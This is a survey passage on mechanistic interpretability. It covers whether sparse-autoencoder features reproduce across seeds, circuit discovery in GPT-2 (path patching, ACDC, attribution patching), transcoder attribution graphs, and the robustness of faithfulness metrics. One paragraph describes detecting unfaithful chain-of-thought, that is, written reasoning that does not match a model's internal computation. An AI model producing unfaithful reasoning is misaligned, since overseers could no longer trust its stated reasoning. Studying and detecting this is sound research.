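If SAEs recover the network's own directions, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs so that the overall similarity between partners was as high as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding vector of its partner.

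By this measure, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each on Pythia 160M shared 42% of them, and two with 131,000 each on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had high-scoring labels, so a clear label doesn't show that a latent is reproducible. ReLU SAEs with the older penalty on activation size agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller GPT-2 SAEs had found over 90% overlap. SAEs also agreed more when they were trained longer, and less when their dictionaries were larger.

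Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent of one SAE had a match in the others. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of them. That is higher than the Pythia figure, but they used a different model and a smaller dictionary, and compared only decoder vectors. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

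The unstable latents had much less effect on the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because the unstable ones were active less often, but this still damaged the predictions far less than removing the stable ones. The unstable latents mostly responded to word fragments, punctuation and other surface patterns.

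Together, the unstable latents of one SAE spanned a region of activation space similar to the one spanned by another SAE's unstable latents, so they were not just noise. SAEs trained with different seeds seem to describe the same region using different directions, much as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. This would be expected if some concepts occupy several dimensions, as the days of the week do, because the subspace for such a concept is reproducible even though the individual latents are not. Stability alone doesn't prove that the network uses a latent, since SAEs trained with the same loss function can make the same mistake every time.

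### Would a random network pass the same tests?

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers whose weights they had randomized. A random network has learned nothing about language, so a good test should rate its latents poorly. But on Pythia 6.9B, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control that used the trained network but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

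In the random networks, "coffee" still enters as the same vector each time, and the control suggests that enough of that vector may survive the random layers for an SAE to detect it. Latents in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those in the trained network responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, a difference the scores didn't capture. The scores separated trained from random networks better in small models, as Bricken and colleagues had found with a one-layer transformer.

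Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. In one version they froze the decoder's directions at random values, and in another they froze the encoder. In a third, each decoder direction could move, but only while its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. On Gemma 2 2B, the restricted SAEs did nearly as well as normal ones:

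| Test | Normal SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score of automated labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts through latents | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that point, so the SAE can still learn a good deal. Still, tests that barely distinguish the two kinds of SAE can't show that the normal one has found the model's own units.

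Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the directions they found were common ones. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200. This test is probably harder than finding directions in a real residual stream, because it has so many directions in so few dimensions. But the results show that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the directions that produced them.

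### Comparisons with simpler methods

An SAE might still be useful even if its latents aren't the network's own units. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on two tasks, using 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the detection task, a method had to rank texts that contain a concept above texts that don't, where a score of 0.5 is chance. In the steering task, a language model rated the output from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and stayed fluent.

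| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The benchmark took its concepts from the SAE latents' own labels. If a label was wrong, its latent was tested on a concept it didn't represent. Choosing the latent with labelled examples instead closed most of the gap in detection, so poor labels explain much of that gap. Even then, SAEs only matched word counting at detection, and steering did not improve.

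Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply in *Steering LLMs?* that better labels can help with steering too. They took Stack Exchange posts that users had tagged by topic and looked for latents active on posts with a given tag. After filtering out latents with little effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each. On several forums, the latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though prompting was still better.

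Part of this gain may come from easier concepts, because prompting also scored higher with the new labels. Picking the 50 best matches from a dictionary of 131,000 latents shows that some latents steer well, but not that a typical one does. The method also needs labelled data, which removes some of the appeal of SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues cite two more negative results from 2025. In a study of sparse probing, Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs generalise poorly across tasks, and Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAEs underperform in practical applications.

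All the comparisons in *AxBench* start from a known concept, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge the supervised methods require. SAEs don't need one, so this kind of benchmark can't measure how useful they are for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. Engels and colleagues used SAEs to find candidates, including the circles of days and months, and then got evidence that the circles matter by intervening on the models. An SAE used to find candidates doesn't have to be atomic or reproducible, although an incomplete one will miss some concepts without any sign that it has.

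### Looking for units in the weights

Parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues proposed in 2025, divides up the network's weights instead of its activations:

> W = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

The method trains a set of components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and only a few should be needed for any given input. If removing all the others leaves the output for that input unchanged, those few are the candidate mechanisms for it. The method assumes that mechanisms are simple pieces of the weights that add together, and that the network needs only a few of them at a time. It doesn't assume that a concept is a direction in activation space, so a single component could in principle handle a whole circle of weekdays.

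Finding the right basis is still a problem. For example, a layer that copies two numbers has the 2 × 2 identity matrix as its weights. That matrix can be split into one component that copies the first number and another that copies the second, or into two components that copy whatever lies along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both pairs add up to the same matrix. If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first split needs one component per input and the second needs two, which is a reason to prefer the first. If the inputs are spread evenly around a circle, neither split needs fewer components, so the data give no reason to prefer either.

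## How are circuits found, and what do they leave out?

Neurons, dictionary latents and weight components are all candidate units for describing a network, but a behaviour usually depends on many units acting in sequence. Researchers therefore look for the circuit behind the behaviour and try to work out what each part does.

Many later papers test their methods on the circuit that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes in GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The circuit completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Later patching experiments borrowed this task. The researchers tested the model on 100,000 sentences, generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The correct name had a higher logit than the repeated one in 99.3% of the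 sentences, and the average difference was 3.56.

### Tracing the answer backwards

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards, looking at each step for the heads that feed the ones they had already found. Ordinary activation patching can't isolate such a link, because a change to one head reaches the output through every later head. They therefore introduced path patching, which lets the change travel by one route only. To measure what head h sends directly to a later component r, they did the following:

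1. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and saved both sets of activations.
2. They ran the original sentence again with h set to its value from the second sentence and every other head held at its original value. The MLP blocks could respond. They recorded the input that r would now receive.
3. They ran the original sentence once more, changed only that input to r, and let everything after r respond. The fall in the logit difference shows how much the route from h to r matters.

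When r was the final output, three heads stood out. They attend mainly to "Mary" and copy whatever name they attend to, so Wang and colleagues called them name movers. The next step was to find out why these heads attend to "Mary" and not "John". Path patching into their queries led to four more heads, and repeating the procedure led to the rest of the circuit. It has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
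|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Mark the word after the first "John" as preceded by "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition using the previous-token marks |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Bring the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
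| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

Together, the heads carry out a simple algorithm: find the names, rule out the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pass on two signals, one for the repeated name and one for the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching these heads from sentences in which only one signal was reversed. Reversing the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the position signal lowered it to −0.99, so the model now gave the wrong name the higher logit. The circuit therefore relies more on the repeated name's position than on the name itself. The induction heads, which usually predict the next token, contribute to this position signal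 instead, so knowing a head's usual role is not enough to tell what it does in a particular circuit.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%, an early example of self-repair. They then looked for heads that had become important and kept eight as backup heads, using a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers in the intact model, so the researchers partly chose where the circuit ends.

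### Does the circuit account for the behaviour?

To test their explanation, Wang and colleagues set three criteria. Let F(M) be the whole model's average logit difference and F(C) the circuit's, measured with every head outside the circuit set to its average on sentences with three unrelated names. (The scores depend on that choice of ablation.) K is any set of heads in the circuit, and v is a single head:

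> faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small
>
> completeness: |F(M without K) − F(C without K)| should be small for every K
>
> minimality: |F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)| should be large for some K, for every v

Completeness matters when a model has two separate routes to the same answer. A circuit that contains only one of them is faithful, because one route is enough to produce the answer. But if we remove that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still reaches the answer by the other route.

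The faithfulness gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. For minimality, every head made a difference of at least 1% of the model's score for some K, which is a low bar. The completeness gap was small when K was a random set of heads or a whole class. But a search that built K one head at a time to maximize the gap found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't say what the circuit was missing.

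"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a simpler circuit with half as many heads and no backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so faithfulness alone would have favoured it even though it was less complete. The completeness test removes the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the model, then compares their performance. The simpler circuit did much worse than the full circuit when K was random or a whole class of heads, but a search for the sets that produced the largest gaps found similarly large ones for both circuits.

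The circuit leaves out the MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues left them running in every test and did not try to explain them. Removing any single block after the first did little harm, but removing all of those blocks at once brought the logit difference to −1.1, so they must do something essential that the diagram doesn't show. The circuit is also less compact than it first appears. It uses 1.1% of the possible pairs of a head and a token position, but it includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%.

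The explanation did yield a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from less than 1%. Inserting another mention of John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues note that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary", which their explanation doesn't cover.

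### Automating the search

Finding this circuit took a lot of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divided such projects into three steps: choosing a behaviour, with prompts and a measure to test it; choosing the units of the circuit; and patching repeatedly to discard connections that don't matter to the behaviour. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the third step.

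ACDC starts with the whole network represented as a graph and works from the output towards the input. At each edge, it replaces the value passing along the edge with the value from a corrupted prompt. It then uses KL divergence to measure how far the output probabilities have moved from the original model's. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently.

In one test of ACDC, GPT-2 Small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in a circuit that researchers had already found by hand, and they covered all five of that circuit's component types.

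The procedure assumes that whatever it discards is noise. But each removal can raise the divergence by almost τ, and thousands of small increases can add up. The order of testing can matter too. If either of two heads can supply the answer, the procedure may remove whichever it tests first, and the other then looks essential. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order changed their results. They also found that ACDC tends to miss components that hurt performance, such as the negative name movers. It never recovered them when they used logit difference as the measure, and it recovered them only at very small thresholds when they used KL divergence.

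ACDC needs a separate run for every edge. Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates all the effects at once:

> effect of an edge ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

Here e is the activation passing along the edge and L is the measure, such as the logit difference. The gradient ∂L/∂e, taken at the clean value, shows how fast L changes as e changes. Scoring every edge takes only one run on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt and one backward pass to compute the gradients. Researchers then keep the edges with the largest absolute scores.

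The estimate assumes that L changes linearly with e. Suppose L = e², and e is 3 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run. Patching lowers L from 9 to 1, a change of −8. But the gradient at 3 is 6, so the estimate is (1 − 3) × 6 = −12. Syed and colleagues compared estimates with real patching effects in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The correlation was fairly weak (R² = 0.27) and, judging by the fitted line, the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects.

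Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe an extension by Hanna and colleagues that reduces this error by combining gradients from several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. In the example, the average gradient between 3 and 1 is 4, which gives the correct answer of −8. In a real network, many activations change together, so the estimate is more accurate but still not exact.

| Method | What it tests | Cost | Main weakness |
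|---|---|---|---|
| Path patching | Routes that a researcher chooses | A few runs per route | The researcher may overlook a route |
| ACDC | Every edge in turn | One run per edge | Results depend on the threshold, measure and order |
| Edge attribution patching | Every edge at once | Two forward runs and one backward pass | Straight-line estimates can be far off |

Despite its errors, edge attribution patching recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. A method can rank edges usefully while getting the sizes of their effects wrong. However, Conmy and colleagues warn that the hand-found circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones, so matching those circuits is weak evidence that a method has found the right one. Syed and colleagues recommend running edge attribution patching first, then ACDC on the edges that remain.

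### One circuit per task, or one per prompt?

These methods usually average over many prompts, which assumes that the model handles all of them in the same way. Some of the prompts about Mary and John introduced Mary first, and others introduced John first. If the model treats the two orders differently, the average may combine mechanisms that never work together on a single prompt.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoided averaging by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method starts with a head that attends from one token to another. It splits the output of earlier components into the directions that the head's queries and keys can read. It then calculates which of these contributions it would have to remove to stop the head attending to that token, and traces those back in turn.

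In GPT-2 Small, the resulting circuits fell into clusters that depended strongly on the order of the names. The heads in different clusters received different signals, so the clusters reflect different ways of identifying the right name. Pythia 160M was more sensitive to small changes in wording. When Franco and colleagues translated the task into other languages, the models reused many of the same components, but the signals between them were often specific to one language.

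*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) divides tasks into variants. Some variants, for example, changed the number of people in the sentence, and others replaced names with single letters. For each variant, the researchers found a circuit from 600 prompts and tested it on others. A circuit from one variant was faithful to another in fewer than half of the pairs. In some pairs, neither circuit worked on the other variant. This mutual failure is stronger evidence of separate mechanisms than a difference between two lists of edges, which could come from noise in the search.

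Conversely, circuits for different tasks can look too similar. An earlier study found that in GPT-2 Medium, the indirect-object circuit shares 78% of its heads with a circuit for naming the colours of objects. The model may be reusing an algorithm, or the shared heads may be ones it needs for almost everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation, because it found that circuits made of whole components also overlap between unrelated tasks, such as addition and the science questions in a test called ARC. It also found that circuits made of neurons were specific to their tasks.

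*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds that the study behind the 78% figure extracted only one circuit per task and used no statistical controls. It also shows that circuits systematically look more accurate when tested by whole heads than when tested edge by edge. Keeping a whole head also keeps connections that the circuit supposedly leaves out, which would explain the difference. Whether behaviours divide into separate parts therefore depends on the size of the parts. The evidence for separation is better for neurons than for heads, and what researchers define as one task may still contain several mechanisms.

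Results may not carry over between models either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites earlier studies which found that GPT-2 Small and Medium use the same indirect-object circuit, while Pythia models of all sizes share a different one.

### Replacing the parts that are hard to read

A circuit that goes beyond attention heads has to include the MLP blocks. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) explains that this is difficult because an interpretable direction typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing a path through all of them can produce an unmanageably large circuit.

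A transcoder goes around the neurons. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it doesn't rebuild the activation it reads. It reads the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, using a few active latents. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

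> a_k = JumpReLU(W_k h_k)
>
> predicted MLP output at layer L = D_1→L a_1 + D_2→L a_2 + … + D_L→L a_L

Here h_k is the residual stream that the latents at layer k read, a_k is the list of their values, and D_k→L holds the directions they write at layer L. Training minimises the difference between predicted and real MLP outputs, plus a penalty for active latents.

Replacing all the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention heads. For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement had 10 million latents and predicted the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with high confidence, so these were relatively hard cases. They also built a replacement with 30 million latents for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger Anthropic model, but the 50% figure does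 not apply to it.

A local replacement model, built separately for each prompt, follows the original model more closely. It adds back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct at each layer and position. It also freezes the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that its output matches the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

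With those parts frozen, each latent has a linear effect on the inputs of later latents. Ameisen and colleagues draw these effects as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the errors and the possible output tokens. The edge from latent s to latent t is:

> edge = a_s × w

where a_s is the value of s on this prompt and w is the strength of its connection to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If s has the value 4 and w is 0.5, for example, s adds 2 to the input of t. All the edges into t add up to its total input, before JumpReLU applies its threshold.

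The error nodes hold the corrections. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an explanation that leads back to an error node stops there.

A full graph can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it to about a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so they group related latents by hand and draw a much simpler diagram.

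### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer to similar sentences, or it could first work out that the state is Texas.

The graph contained both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital. The Texas latents and the naming group together promote "Austin".

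A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but hardly affected the group for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. They then suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California latents from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

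The last result is good evidence that an intermediate representation of the state affects the answer. It doesn't show how much the normal answer depends on the two-step route rather than the shortcut. The interventions were also strong, since they suppressed latents by setting them to negative multiples of their original values rather than to zero. Some of the agreement between the graph and the effects on other latents was automatic, because the procedure holds activations in the earlier layers fixed. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

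### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their case studies as examples of success, and even those capture only a small part of what the model does.

One reason is that freezing attention removes it from the explanation. For Ameisen and colleagues' example prompt, "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that information from the earlier "Sally" leads to the answer "Sally". It leaves out how the induction heads find the earlier "Sally", the step that the older analysis of two-layer transformers explained. Franco and colleagues' tracing method also explains attention. On the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B, it shows one path in which information about "state" moves to the word "containing", which the model then matches with "Dallas".

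Errors can also hide the computation, so they can't always be treated as noise. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled letters, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

The graphs also show only active latents, but a model's answer can depend on a latent staying inactive. For instance, Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. To find these latents, researchers have to compare prompts with and without a familiar name, so they must already suspect the mechanism.

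### Does the replacement compute in the same way?

A replacement model can give the same output as the original network by a different method. Ameisen and colleagues found a likely example with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". When they trained a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer version reduced the repeated Copenhagen steps to latents in the first layer, so the graph no longer showed this interaction. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model does strengthen the answer in stages, the graph misrepresents how the model reaches it.

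They also tested the match more systematically by changing latents and comparing the effects in the local replacement with those in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries matched the original's top token more often, but they were no better at reproducing the effects of these changes and made larger errors in the effects' sizes. A replacement that matches the original's outputs more closely therefore doesn't necessarily match its mechanisms more closely.

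The graphs did better at identifying which latents influence one another. Their estimates of that influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the results of ablating latents in the original model. This makes the graphs a good source of hypotheses, provided that researchers then test those hypotheses on the original model.

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares the reasoning a model writes out with graphs from a transcoder-based replacement model, and treats a mismatch as a sign that the written reasoning is unfaithful. Its detector outperformed earlier ones on four datasets. But a mismatch could also arise because the replacement model works differently from the original. The detector's accuracy also doesn't establish that the graphs follow the original model's steps, because a detector can score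 well using anything that correlates with unfaithful reasoning.

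## What does a faithfulness score establish?

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness score, even though a circuit, like a replacement model, can match the original network's output without working in the same way. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg urged researchers to separate faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the way a model reached its answer, from plausibility, meaning how convincing people find it. The label "coffee" for a latent that also responds to "coffin" is plausible but not very faithful. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeat their point that faithfulness is a matter of degree, because every explanation leaves something out. A numerical score therefore makes sense, but the usual score compares only outputs, while Jacovi and Goldberg's definition concerns the process that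 produces them.

### Sufficiency, necessity and completeness

Let m be a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference. M is the whole model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. The completeness gap comes from the indirect-object study, where K is any set of components in the circuit.

> sufficiency = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))
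>
> necessity = (m(M) − m(M without C)) / (m(M) − m(∅))
>
> completeness gap = |m(M without K) − m(C without K)|

In most papers, "faithfulness" refers to the sufficiency formula, also called normalised recovery. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than a fully ablated model, and a score of 1 means it matches the whole model.

Suppose a model has three attention heads, A, B and D. A and B can each compute the right answer. Either one raises the logit difference by 4, and having both adds nothing more. D always lowers it by 1.

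| Heads left running | Logit difference | Normalised recovery |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and D (whole model) | 3 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A and D | 3 | 1 |
| B and D | 3 | 1 |
| A | 4 | 1.33 |
| B | 4 | 1.33 |
| D | −1 | −0.33 |

A circuit made up of A and D gets a perfect sufficiency score. But if we remove A from both the model and the circuit, the model's logit difference stays at 3 because B takes over, while the circuit's drops to −1. The completeness gap is 4, which is more than the model's entire logit difference. Disabling A to stop the behaviour would have no effect. The circuit's necessity is (3 − 4)/3 = −0.33, because removing A and D leaves B active without D's negative contribution.

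The table also shows why these ratios can fall below 0 or above 1. The circuit containing only A scores 1.33 because it leaves out a component that hurts performance. That score is therefore not better than 1 if the aim is to describe what the model does. A circuit containing only D scores below 0 because it favours the wrong answer.

### How the measurement changes the score

Miller and colleagues list six choices that go into a faithfulness test: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components or the edges between them, what value to put in their place, which token positions to change, whether to destroy the original signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two used the same set of choices.

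They then retested the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small, which had originally recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Ablating edges instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, with edges ablated at specific token positions, had a median well above 100%. Scores fell when edges were ablated at every token position. Scores also tended to fall when the replacement activations came from a single other prompt instead of an average, though not significantly for edges. The circuit scored higher on sentences that named the repeated person first, and its score rose with the number of prompts used to compute the average activations.

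A faithfulness score can even depend on whether we average across prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The circuit's average is 2 and the model's is 2.25, so the circuit recovers 89%. If we instead calculate the percentage for each prompt and then average, we get (75% + 200%)/2 = 137.5%. The original study averaged first. When Miller and colleagues calculated the percentages first, the score rose substantially.

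Large errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit imitates the model fairly well on average but not on many of the prompts.

Miller and colleagues show why there may be no single correct test of faithfulness, using a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program instead of training it. The program calculates what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter x. One edge in the network carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Setting that edge to zero breaks the program, so the edge counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation. Replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing, so the edge doesn't count under that test. Three automated search methods had seemed to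 miss part of the true circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly when Miller and colleagues defined it using the same kind of ablation as the search and had every method search over edges.

The choice of ablation therefore affects what a faithfulness score measures. With zero ablation, a circuit for the sentences about Mary and John has to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. If activations are instead replaced with their averages over similar sentences, the circuit only has to include whatever selects the right name.

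### Testing what a component is supposed to do

These scores test whether a set of components is enough to produce a behaviour, but not whether the researcher has correctly described what each component does. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests the description as well. The researcher states which information each component depends on, then replaces the component's activation with one from a random input that matches the original on that information but may differ in every other way. Components that supposedly don't matter get activations from arbitrary inputs. If the description is right, the model's performance should hardly change.

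For example, suppose someone claims that the S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit pass on only the position where the repeated name first appeared. We could replace these heads' outputs with their outputs on a sentence that has different names but where the repeated name first appears in the same position. Since the heads also carry a signal about the name itself, the logit difference would probably fall, and the claim would fail.

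A full test applies these replacements separately along every path through the network. As Miller and colleagues point out, the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the full test is often impractical. Passing also means little if the description is too vague. For example, a claim that every component depends on the entire input allows no replacements, so it passes automatically.

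Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. They compare it with experiments on zebra finches, in which temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect came partly from the disturbance to other circuits, so it did not show what the region does. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the operation they think a component performs, then predict which later activations should change when they alter that component and which should stay the same.

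### What the MIB benchmark measures

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, fixed the prompts, ablations and measures so that researchers could compare methods on equal terms. The benchmark covers four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, and tasks that include indirect objects, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. For circuits, it calculates normalised recovery at sizes ranging from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them, and draws a curve through the results. It then takes two areas:

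> CPR = area under the recovery curve
>
> CMD = area between the curve and 1

A high CPR means a method finds components that help performance. A CMD near 0 means its circuits behave like the model, including where the model does badly. In the example with three heads, leaving out D improves CPR and worsens CMD.

Edge attribution patching with gradients averaged over several points did best overall. Its CMD ranged from 0.00 to 0.22, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. Patching each edge to measure its effect exactly was not reliably better. Exact patching scored 0.02 on indirect objects in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen 2.5, and in a model trained to contain a known circuit, it was worse than random guessing at identifying the right edges. One reason may be that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. They also suggest that the effects of removing edges one at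 a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes later entries that improved on some of these results. One team discarded edges that seemed to help on one sample of prompts and hurt on another. The same report lists a CPR of 3.20 for gradient-based circuits in Gemma 2, which means the circuits favoured the right name far more strongly than the full model does. The method's CMD on that task was only 0.04. A CPR of 3.20 implies a CMD of at least 2.20, so no single series of circuits could get both scores. The method must have kept different edges for each measure, so a claim that it finds "the circuit" needs to specify which measure was used.

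The benchmark's other track tests claims about variables inside the model. Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. Adding 17 + 25 requires a carry, but adding 30 + 47 doesn't. If we run the model on 17 + 25 and replace only its "carry" variable with the value from 30 + 47, it should answer 32 instead of 42. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and the score is the proportion of swaps in which the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. If the model and the algorithm respond alike to all matching swaps, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the model.

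Distributed alignment search, which trains its directions to do well on this score, scored highest. Selecting among sparse-autoencoder latents worked no better than selecting among the raw entries of the activation vector. For the variable that records the right answer's position in a multiple-choice question, the averages across layers in Gemma 2 were 77% for alignment search, 63% for raw entries and 51% for latents. No method convincingly found the "carry" variable. Mueller and colleagues say that the models may not have this variable, or may store it in a nonlinear form, so the low score doesn't show whether the variable exists.

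### Comparing the score with chance

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns the usual goals for a circuit into statistical tests. Equivalence requires the circuit and the model to outperform each other about equally often. Independence requires the model's performance without the circuit to be unrelated to its original performance. Minimality requires every edge in the circuit to matter more than edges added at random.

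| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

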